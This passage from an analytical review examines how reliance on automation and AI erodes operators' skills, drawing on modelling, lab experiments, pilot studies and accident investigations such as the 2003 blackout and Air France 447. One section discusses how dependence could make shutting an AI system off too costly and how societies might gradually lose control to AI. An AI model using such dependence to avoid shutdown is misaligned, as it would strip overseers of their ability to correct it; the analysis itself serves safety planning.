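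Planned practice gives people the same exercise while the AI is available as a backup. In the simulation, making people do 20 per cent of tasks unaided raised capability by 92 per cent, from 0.159 to 0.305. That is just above 0.3, the threshold below which Park and colleagues treat capability as having collapsed. Capability passed 0.5 only when people did 40 per cent of tasks themselves.

#### How slow recovery is

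Park and colleagues argue that people regain a skill far more slowly than they lose it, because learning depends on what they already know. On their model's standard settings, people with no skill left start to relearn at 0.0005 per step once the AI is switched off, while fully skilled people who delegate everything lose 0.03 per step. While the AI remains available, people have little reason to stop delegating, so relearning may never begin.

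From this, Park and colleagues conclude that a society that delegated for ten years would need centuries to recover, and they put the climb from zero to half capability at about 2,000 steps. Their own equation gives about 92, because learning speeds up as capability grows. Capability takes 69 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.1 under full delegation, and the same number to climb back with no delegation. Recovery does start slowly in the model, but it doesn't take centuries. Actual recovery could still be slow for reasons outside the equations, such as scrapped equipment and lost trainers.

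#### What the data support

To estimate the rates of forgetting, Park and colleagues took one measured decline from each of four fields (education, medicine, navigation and aviation) and calculated the rate that would produce it. One measurement per field is not enough to test the equation itself. For aviation, they also treated 38 per cent of pilots failing a task as a 38 per cent loss of skill. They then fitted the first equation to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit was close, but scores may have fallen for many other reasons, and the exercise did not test the equation for delegation.

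Park and colleagues chose equations whose form produces the two stable outcomes and the slow start to relearning, but the threshold comes from the simulation. In the equations alone, the outcome in which people keep their skills disappears only when K reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute its disappearance at a lower K in the simulation to random variation. The starting point probably matters too, since the simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and the same settings can lead to different outcomes from different starting points. K* ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92 in other versions of the simulation, so the model consistently produces some threshold. Park and colleagues call K* a hypothesis and say that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold.

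A utility could not use the threshold as a safety limit, because Park and colleagues estimate K from scores on professional exams and coding tests. Models from 2024 and 2025 score 0.94 to 0.96 on these, but the scores don't measure how well an AI would run a waterworks or whether any waterworks uses one.

### Why dependence can defeat the off switch

People who can't do a machine's work may be unable to stop it without serious harm, even when they can reach the switch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) accepts that switching off an AI system is often a practical safeguard. It works if people notice the danger in time, can reach the components responsible and can stop them without creating a greater hazard. Dependence makes the last condition harder to meet. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical means to shut a system down, yet hesitate because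 it has no workable alternative.

Suppose engineers suspect that the AI running a region's pumps has a flaw that could cause $1 billion of damage. Shutting it down would cost the region $50 million with a working fallback and $300 million without one, the same invented figures as for a failure in the earlier example. If a shutdown would prevent all the damage, it is worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 5 per cent with the fallback, or 30 per cent without it. At a chance of 20 per cent, sensible managers would switch the AI off only if they had a fallback.

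Kulveit and colleagues describe how a whole society could reach this position without any AI resisting control. In their account, economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. Workers can strike, officials can refuse orders, and states that depend on taxes have reason to keep their citizens productive. As AI replaces this work, people lose that influence, even if they still vote and politicians still nominally decide. They expect competition to drive the change, because firms that insist on close human oversight would lose ground to firms that do not. They also expect the change to weaken society's usual means of correcting its course, possibly beyond recovery.

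Competition is probably a weaker pressure in water and power supply than in finance or logistics, because many water and power operators are local monopolies. Tight budgets are more likely to put pressure on them. Jedlička (2026) objects more generally, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and many historical trends have reversed. The members of Congress who asked what would replace the FAA's SMART tool if it failed are a small example of this. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but think that firms enriched by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion. Neither Jedlička nor Kulveit and colleagues measure how strong these forces are.

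A more modest version of the off-switch argument depends less on such forecasts. Sienicki and Sienicki do not think loss of control is inevitable, and say that independent fallbacks, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions would make switching off less disruptive. They do not estimate how often organisations lack these things.

### Skills that societies can afford to lose

Few people can now work out a square root on paper, shoe a horse or navigate by the stars. Losing these and many other skills did societies little harm because the replacements were robust. If a calculator breaks, its owner can borrow another, and other calculators keep working. In Perrow's terms, calculators are loosely coupled.

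People can also put the time they save to better use. Park and colleagues tested this by adding a second skill to their model. In the model, people who spent the time freed from one skill on the other ended slightly more capable overall than they began. The gain disappeared once AI became good at both skills. Park and colleagues argue that calculators are harmless because they cover only 1 per cent of mental tasks, against 80 per cent for AI in 2030. Both figures are rough judgements.

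The reply is right that losing a skill is not in itself dangerous, but it relies on examples that turned out well and holds only while the replacement stays robust. Unlike calculators, pumps that share software can all stop at once, and a town cannot find another water supply the same day. Even a robust machine needs people who can maintain it. Drivers no longer start their cars with a crank, but mechanics still have to know how to repair a starter motor.

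A fallback therefore doesn't always have to preserve the old manual skill. At the pumping station, a mechanical float switch wired to bypass the controller could start the pump whenever the water fell too low. Staff wouldn't need to remember how to regulate the tank by hand, but they would still have to check that the float moved freely.

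## Experiments and field studies of people who rely on automation

If Bainbridge was right that reliable automation leaves people less able to take over, researchers should be able to measure both complacency and skill decay. Complacency can appear within minutes, so it is fairly easy to study in a laboratory. Skill decay may take months or years, and much of the evidence comes from testing professionals who have spent most of their careers working with automation.

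### Missing what the monitor misses

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. In two experiments, 40 people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer over four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught, stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and switched between the two levels every 10 minutes for others.

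After about 20 minutes, people working with the constant routine detected substantially fewer of its failures than those working with the variable one. The constant condition included a routine that was consistently poor, so predictability, as well as good performance, seems to have dulled people's attention. But when participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

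Complacency in this experiment therefore looks more like a way of dividing attention than like laziness. People with three jobs took some attention away from the one a machine was already doing. Control-room staff are usually in the same position, because they answer alarms and send out crews while software runs the pumps. Giving them fewer things to do at once would probably help more than telling them to be more vigilant.

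The experiment cannot show how people behave after years with a system that hardly ever fails. Its routine had to fail often enough for Parasuraman and colleagues to count the misses within a few sessions, whereas a good industrial controller might miss one fault in several years. An operator who has never seen the controller miss a fault has even less reason to look for one, but a two-hour experiment cannot measure how much less.

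### More automation, harder takeovers

Automated systems differ in how much of a task they do. Researchers often divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At a pumping station, software might read the tank level, forecast that the tank will run low tonight, recommend starting the pump at nine o'clock, and start it. Software can also do more or less within each stage. For example, it might list three possible starting times, or pick one and start the pump unless somebody objects. Software that reaches later stages, or does more within a stage, has a higher "degree of automation".

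Wickens and several co-authors expected a higher degree of automation to help people while it works and to hurt them more when it stops. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe testing this idea with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation.

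Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used rankings. It ranked the designs in each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by how well people performed, treating two designs as tied if their difference in performance was not statistically significant. It then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. For three designs, tau is +1 if the rankings match, +0.33 if one of the three pairs is reversed, and −1 if all three are.

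Across 16 experiments, tau between the amount of automation and performance averaged +0.51 while the automation worked, so more automation generally meant better results. Nine experiments also tested people after the automation had broken down completely and they had to do the task by hand. In that condition tau averaged −0.34, so people who had relied on more automation tended to do worse. Five of the nine experiments showed this pattern.

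The evidence on what explains the decline is weaker. One possible explanation is a loss of situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next. With more automation, situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Perceived workload rose with more automation in two experiments and fell in six.

The pattern was strongest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, because the other four did not test a return to manual work. People who choose each action themselves may remember the situation better, which would help them when they have to work without the automation.

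This distinction matters for advisory AI, which people often consider safe because a person makes the final decision. ERCOT's forecasts provide analysis, whereas the FAA's SMART tool also suggests routes, which is closer to choosing the action. If the experimental pattern holds for these tools, staff would find it harder to work without SMART than without ERCOT's forecasts. The experiments predate both tools, so this is a prediction the FAA and ERCOT could test.

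A planner can't use tau to set staffing levels or response times because it measures the order of the results, not the size of the differences. A takeover that lasts ten seconds longer counts the same as one that lasts ten minutes longer. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students, most of whom had only just learned the task. They had no long-held skill to lose, so their poor performance after a breakdown must have had other causes, such as surprise, inattention or too little manual practice.

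### Do trained crews show the same pattern?

Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear power plant crews. The crews carried out realistic procedures in a simulator of a whole control room, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from software that guided them through the steps. Their situation awareness improved as the software did more, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures, and they advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

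Wickens and his co-authors replied that the experiment had not properly tested their claim. Their most persuasive objection is that a valve in the simulated plant's pressure relief system failed to close, but the software that helped the crews kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when people lose that help. Testing it at a waterworks would mean switching off the control software and seeing how staff coped. The nuclear experiment was more like giving them a burst main while all their screens still worked.

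Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a real difference. However, the crews reported feeling more out of touch as the software did more.

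Although Wickens and colleagues were defending their own meta-analysis, they concede that it included little evidence from real operators and regard the question as open. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, offer some support for the laboratory results. They studied expert operators in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation, and report that their findings confirm some of what earlier researchers found with novices and simple tasks.

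The nuclear results are encouraging for an operator who wants software to help staff deal with broken equipment, but they are much less reassuring about what would happen if a cyberattack or a faulty update disabled the software.

### What airline pilots keep and lose

Airline pilots are a good group for studying skill decay because they learned to fly by hand and then spent years supervising automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator at NASA. The pilots were paid volunteers who worked for US airlines. They averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a programmed route and tracks the aircraft's position.

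#### Flying by hand

The pilots flew an arrival, an approach to landing and a missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. They flew some of these phases with the autopilot and some from the basic instruments. In others they flew by hand but followed a flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, while an autothrottle managed engine power. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all these aids switched off.

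The pilots had kept most of their hand-flying skill. On arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in 1 of 48 assignments with the autopilot and in 5 of 48 in each hand-flown arrangement. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of 16 pilots could easily miss a moderate decline. On the approach, neither the amount of automation nor recent practice made a significant difference.

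Unexpectedly, pilots flying the missed approach were off by more than 10 knots on 12 of 32 speed assignments when they steered by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, but on only 2 of 32 when they flew from the basic instruments. Casner and colleagues had also seen more errors on arrival, and suspected that pilots might not fully understand the autothrottle when it runs without the autopilot. A half-automated mode can therefore be harder to handle than manual control, so an organisation that plans to fall back on such a mode has to let its staff practise it.

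#### Knowing where the aircraft is

Pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that accompanies manual flight. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and asked 16 pilots to navigate by radio beacons. All had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen could tune the beacon and fly to it. After that, 4 failed to set the course for the final approach, 7 misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, 3 descended below the published minimum altitude, and 6 flew the wrong heading when they climbed away. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

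The pilots struggled to keep track of where they were and what they had to do next. Four of them failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Forgetting which buttons to press does not explain these errors, because nearly all the pilots could still operate the equipment.

#### Working out what has failed

Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that warns pilots about them. During the first two faults, other cockpit instruments still read correctly. The third made every airspeed reading wrong, which is how the loss of Air France flight 447 began.

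| Fault (16 pilots each) | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Left the assigned altitude or heading, or neared a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Skewed heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| False airspeed | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, and most identified the problem, but often too late to avoid the consequences. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter left their assigned altitude. In the airspeed test, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, as they should, but only 5 added power. Half the pilots had the problem under control after no more than two warnings, while the others had between 4 and 13 warnings.

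Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar faults. If so, a training record shows that someone has rehearsed certain failures, but is little guide to how they would handle a new one.

#### Attention or lost skill?

An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7 per cent when they flew from the basic instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow what the automation does, but lose them if they don't watch it.

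That explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. With 16 pilots, the true correlation with navigation errors could be from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots whose attention drifts may fly less accurately with any equipment. The study had no comparison group of pilots who had worked without automation and no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it shows which skills were weak but not how far they had declined.

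The error rates may be higher or lower than those on real flights. The second pilot in the simulator was part of the experiment and had been told not to point out problems, whereas a real pilot would normally have a colleague's help and a working alert system. But pilots who volunteer for such a test may be more confident than average, which could make the rates too low.

### Recent practice and long experience

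In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to perform five basic manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. This is a gloomier result for hand-flying than that of Casner and colleagues, but the disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as being 300 feet too high. A pilot can fall short of the certificate standard with smaller errors and still fly well enough to land the aircraft.

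Two German studies examined what helps pilots maintain their manual flying skills. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from the same European airline. The researchers chose pilots at random and the airline put the test on their work schedules, so nobody volunteered except two replacements. The captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours and the first officers about 3,400, but the captains had made only 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, compared with 16.6 for the first officers.

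Twenty-seven captains and 30 first officers each flew a simulated night approach to Munich. The autopilot failed after a missed approach, and the pilot had to land by hand, following a radio beam that marks the path to the runway. The captains were more experienced, but their typical deviation from the beam was more than twice that of the first officers, both sideways and vertically. Seven captains and two first officers strayed beyond the limit for keeping a licence.

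The difference in typical deviation was very unlikely to be chance. The difference in the number of pilots beyond the limit is less certain, since a gap of seven pilots to two, or larger, would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time if the groups were equally good. The groups also differed in ways other than practice. The captains were on average 20 years older than the first officers, and their aircraft type was more than four times as heavy. The captains' last two training sessions had concentrated on making decisions, while the first officers had practised flying by hand.

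In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets fly a similar approach from the basic instruments. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and the long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted accuracy significantly better than time since flight school or total flying experience. Because the study tested both ranks from both fleets, rank can't account for the whole gap between long-haul and short-haul pilots, though aircraft type might still account for some of it.

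Long experience therefore doesn't reliably show that someone can take over. A waterworks that counts on someone who ran the pumps by hand for 20 years should check when that person last did it. The German results also suggest that automation erodes skills by taking away practice, and that it may do little harm where people still get enough practice. Short-haul pilots use automation too, but they take off and land far more often than long-haul pilots.

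Haslbeck and Hoermann describe the gap between the fleets as erosion, but they tested each pilot only once, so their comparison cannot show how fast anyone's skill declined or how quickly long-haul pilots would regain their accuracy. An airline could measure the recovery by giving its long-haul pilots a week of practice and testing them again.

### Skill over months and years

Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots in instrument flying until they were proficient, then retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they were significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the steps, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations. Casner and colleagues found much the same pattern in pilots who had kept flying but had left these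 tasks to a computer.

In *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a report for the FAA, researchers at the aerospace company Honeywell studied longer absences from flying. They compared 24 Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 pilots in three groups of eight: one flying regularly, one away for 6 to 12 months, and one away for 12 to 24 months. Each pilot completed seven scenarios covering a flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles.

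The knowledge pilots were most likely to lose included facts about how the flight management system, autopilot and autothrottle work and affect one another. Their skill at gathering information, combining it and estimating from it also appeared to decay more than their skill at planning, predicting and communicating. Pilots who had been away for over a year gathered and combined information slightly less often. But time away did not explain all the differences, and with eight people in a group, one or two weak pilots could shift the result.

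Lubold and colleagues studied pilots who had stopped flying altogether, which is different from flying every day with a computer in charge. Their results are still relevant to planning a fallback, because the people an organisation would call back in an emergency may have retired or changed jobs. Those people would need a reminder of both the manual task and how the current software behaves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations at four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI software that highlights possible growths in the bowel. It included only examinations that doctors carried out without the software. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months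 afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. Allowing for chance, the true drop lies between about 2 and 10 percentage points.

The design can't establish that the software caused the drop. No centre in the comparison went without AI, so other changes between the two periods, such as in the mix of patients or the doctors' workload, could have contributed. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose the ability to recognise a growth. They may instead have got used to the software's help and looked less carefully even when working without it. Such complacency might be easier to reverse than a lost skill. Testing the same doctors after several months without the software could help to distinguish the two.

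An organisation can also lose a skill without anyone noticing until the software is gone. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software to do part of their work. When the firm stopped using the software, it found that they could no longer do that work themselves. Frimpong cites the earlier paper in his argument about withdrawn AI systems.

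One firm cannot show how common this is, and nobody tested the accountants before they came to depend on the software. But the case covers years of ordinary work, while the laboratory experiments measure how people respond when help disappears after minutes or hours. Multiplying the experimental results by the number of years a system has been running would therefore not show how fast skills decay. Measuring that rate would require testing how well the same staff work by hand before automation and every year afterwards, alongside colleagues who kept practising.

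## Accident investigations: operators who could not take over

When an automated system fails, people who run an ambulance service, a ship, a power grid or an aircraft cannot take their time, as the accounting firm could, to find out what they have forgotten. Official investigators used recordings, computer logs and testimony to reconstruct what operators saw and did in four such failures between 1992 and 2009. Lack of practice explains some of what went wrong, but in two of the cases the operators did not know for most of the time that they needed to take over.

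### London's ambulances, 1992

In 1992 the London Ambulance Service was introducing a computer system to record emergency calls, track every ambulance and choose which one to send. For months staff used it with a paper backup. The computer printed each call, and small teams covering three parts of London corrected its records or picked a different ambulance when its choice looked wrong.

At 7 a.m. on 26 October, managers took the paper away. They also rearranged the control room, separated the staff who chose ambulances from those who spoke to crews by radio, and told staff to use only the ambulances the computer proposed. According to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), 81 reported faults were still outstanding that day. The service had classed two of them as severe degradation.

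The software needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. Radio messages failed to get through, and crews sometimes pressed the wrong status button or none. Staff had caught many of these errors when they worked on paper, but now the errors accumulated. The computer sent two ambulances to the same incident, or sent a distant ambulance, and put calls it had already assigned back in the queue. Warnings scrolled off the screens before staff could deal with them, and the backlog slowed the software. People still waiting for an ambulance rang again, and the average wait for an answer peaked at about ten minutes.

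Staff could see that the service was failing, but no component had broken, and the inquiry concluded that the software had worked as designed. Crews carried fewer patients on those two days than on an average day that month. Staff had no paper record to fall back on, because managers had removed it on the morning they began to depend fully on the computer.

On the afternoon of 27 October staff went back to using printouts alongside the computer, and this worked reasonably well for a week. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November the computer slowed down and then froze. Three weeks earlier a programmer had accidentally left in some code that used up a little memory each time the system sent out an ambulance, and the memory had now run out. A standby server should have taken over, but the supplier had set up the switchover only for the paperless version of the system. Nobody had tested it with the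 printers attached, and they seem to have kept it from working.

Restarting the computers did not help. Staff listened to recordings of recent calls to make sure they had missed none, then worked entirely on paper and sent ambulances by radio and telephone, with little disruption.

### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot followed a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. About an hour into the voyage, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading and ignores drift. For the next 33 hours, wind and sea pushed the ship slowly westward.

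The signs of this change were faint, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The receiver chirped for one second, like a wristwatch, and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. It had a connection for an external alarm, but nobody had attached one. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot went on steering by the false positions. The autopilot came from another manufacturer, whose engineers had expected a receiver without satellite data to send blanks or stop sending.

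The officers relied on a louder alarm, which sounded if the receiver's position and the autopilot's own estimate were more than 200 metres apart. Earlier faults had usually set it off. This time both positions came from the same speed and compass readings, so they matched, and the alarm stayed silent while the ship drifted 17 nautical miles off course.

An officer marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but took that position from the same receiver. The ship also had Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, which showed the correct position when the crew checked it after the accident. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two systems, because regular comparisons should have revealed the growing gap.

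There were other clues that evening. At about 6.45 p.m. the chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The echo probably came from a different buoy, some 15 miles from the right one. The second officer, who relieved him at eight, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the satellite display showed the ship on course. Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the lanes do not normally see, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer did nothing. The shallow-water alarm was still at its harbour setting of zero. At 10.25 p.m. the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

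The bridge had everything the officers needed to navigate without satellites, apparently in working order, but they had no routine for using it when nothing seemed wrong. The satellite system had been reliable for three and a half years, and the NTSB cited experiments on complacency by Parasuraman and colleagues to explain why the officers had stopped checking it.

### The North American blackout, 2003

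On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario lost electricity, some for days. The trouble began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose control room depended on software that sounded an alarm and displayed a message whenever a line or power station went outside its limits. Operators cannot watch thousands of readings at once, so they generally took silence to mean that the grid was healthy.

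The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives this sequence, in Eastern Daylight Time:

- **14:14** The alarm program stalls. Neither the operators nor the computer staff notice.
- **14:27** A main transmission line disconnects and reconnects itself. A neighbouring utility phones about it five minutes later, but FirstEnergy's operators have no alarm or record of the event.
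- **14:41** The server running the alarm program fails. Its software moves to a standby server, taking the stalled program with it.
- **14:54** The standby server fails too. An automatic message reaches the computer staff, who do not tell the operators.
- **15:05** FirstEnergy loses the first of three main lines that will fail within the hour.
- **15:08** Computer staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed the problem. They do not ask the operators whether the alarms work, and the program is still frozen.
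- **15:39** Smaller lines in northern Ohio begin to fail.
- **15:42** The computer staff learn that the alarms are not working. They and the operators discuss restarting the whole system but decide against it, because the grid is already in a precarious state and a restart would leave them with even fewer functions while it ran.
- **16:06** Another main line fails, and the failures start to spread beyond Ohio.
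- **16:12** The north-eastern grid has broken into separate islands, and much of it is without power.

Although the alarms had failed, the operators' system was still collecting accurate measurements, and they could have searched through the screens by hand had they known they needed to. This would have been slow, because with both servers down a screen could take up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Neighbouring grid operators and FirstEnergy's own field staff also phoned to report trouble, but the control room operators discounted what they heard because it conflicted with their own outdated information.

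FirstEnergy's system did not warn operators that its alarms had stopped working, and the control room had no live wall map to give them a second view of the grid. Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports, from the task force's findings, that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off part of its own system in the Cleveland area. But operators had no reason to take such a drastic step while the grid looked healthy to them.

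### Air France flight 447, 2009

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, with 228 people aboard. The autopilot and automatic engine control were flying the Airbus A330 at about 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were in charge. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the seabed almost two years later.

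At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected and an alarm sounded. The BEA concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes, leaving the aircraft with inconsistent readings (AIN, *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report*, 2012). The flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against a stall. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took over and pulled the nose up sharply. Eleven seconds after the alarm, his colleague said they had lost the speeds.

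By 2:10:36 one of the speed displays was correct again, but the aircraft had lost about 50 knots in the climb. The second co-pilot pointed out that they were climbing and several times told his colleague at the controls to descend. His colleague lowered the nose somewhat. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to support the aircraft, and the remedy is to lower the nose. Instead, the pilot at the controls set the engines to take-off power and pulled the nose up. The aircraft rose to about 38,000 feet and then fell.

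The captain returned at about 2:11:42. Within seconds the speed readings became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute. The pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the correct action, but this brought back the readings and set off the warning that the wrong action had silenced. The recordings end at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Everyone aboard died.

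The crew knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but not why, because its alarm was much more noticeable than the false speed readings. The aircraft would probably have kept flying safely until the correct readings returned if they had held its existing pitch and engine power. All three pilots had practised dealing with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season. The BEA nevertheless pointed to a lack of practical training in flying by hand at high altitude, which was the fallback when the autopilot disconnected. (Practising familiar faults did not help the pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested, either.) The pilot at the controls had flown 61 hours in the previous 30 days but had made only one landing.

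### Knowledge, independent information and time

London appears twice in this comparison, because its control room met two very different failures within ten days.

| Case | Did the operators know the automation had failed? | What independent information did they have? | How long did they have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 26–27 October | They saw the delays but could not tell which records were wrong | Very little, with no paper and minimal voice contact | Hours, with the service already failing |
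| London, 4 November | Yes, the screens froze | Call recordings, radio and telephone | Little, but on a quiet night |
| Royal Majesty | No | Loran-C, radar, lookouts and depth readings | About 33 hours |
| 2003 blackout | Not for most of the time | Accurate measurements and telephone calls | 1 hour 52 minutes before the failures spread |
| Air France 447 | Yes, but not why | Pitch and altitude displays | 46 seconds to the continuous stall warning |

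The ship's officers and the grid operators had by far the most time, but they lost it to silent failures, which give the people in charge no clear signal. FirstEnergy's computer staff learned that the alarms were dead only after 88 of the 112 minutes between the alarm program stalling and the blackout spreading. The officers of the Royal Majesty used none of their 33 hours. A larger reserve, such as a fuller water tank, helps little against silent failures, because the crew does not set out until somebody notices the problem. It would have helped more to follow Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. An alarm that sounded whenever the alarm program stopped responding could have given FirstEnergy's operators well over an hour to act.

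The ship's officers and the grid's operators both had plenty of independent information, but it did not prevent either accident. The officers had no reason to look at Loran-C while a detailed map showed the ship on course, and FirstEnergy's operators believed their own screens over their neighbours' phone calls. Staff therefore have to check a second source routinely, even when nothing seems wrong. Because the more convincing display may be the broken one, they also need to know what to do when two sources disagree.

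On Flight 447, by contrast, the failure set off alarms immediately, and the crew had less than a minute in which recovery was fairly simple. Another alarm would probably have added to the confusion. Of Bainbridge's remedies, a well-rehearsed or automatic response would have suited this failure better.

Staff in the London control room took over successfully on 4 November, the only time operators did so in these events. They knew immediately that the computer had stopped, they could check its last calls against recordings, and they had been working partly by hand for the past week and for months before the October launch. Crews and stations were also used to taking calls by voice. However, the failure came at two in the morning, when few people call ambulances. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry said the hour had kept the disruption small, and it did not test how the same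 staff would have managed at noon.

### What changed afterwards

The chairman of the London Ambulance Service's board resigned on the day the inquiry published its findings (Watts, 1993, *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*). The inquiry called for a new dispatch system, introduced in steps and with fully tested backups, and warned that this could take four years. Hansard (1994), the record of Parliament, mentions a further £14.8 million for the service in 1994–95. The service's dispatch system failed again on New Year's Day 2017, so it still needed a fallback after modernisation. In the service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017), managers describe their contingency plans as comprehensive and multi-layered.

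Two months after the Royal Majesty ran aground, the NTSB issued five urgent recommendations asking shipping organisations and equipment makers to warn operators about the accident and have them check their own systems for similar weaknesses. It later classed the responses to all five as acceptable. After flight 447 crashed, European regulators ordered airlines to replace the type of airspeed probe the aircraft carried, and later required more training in recovering from stalls and other upsets.

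The blackout led to the largest legal change. In 2003 the reliability standards for the North American grid were voluntary. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, FirstEnergy had broken at least four of them. For instance, it did not react within 30 minutes to the loss of a line, and it did not warn its neighbours. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. Congress provided for this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first mandatory standards took effect in the United States in June 2007.

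Penalties give a utility a reason to spend money on training, tree-cutting and better software, but they do less to help an operator who doesn't know that something has failed. FirstEnergy's staff could not have obeyed the 30-minute rule without knowing that a line was out, however large the fine. A standard therefore has to cover the alarms and the checks on them as well as the operators' response.

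### Selection and hindsight

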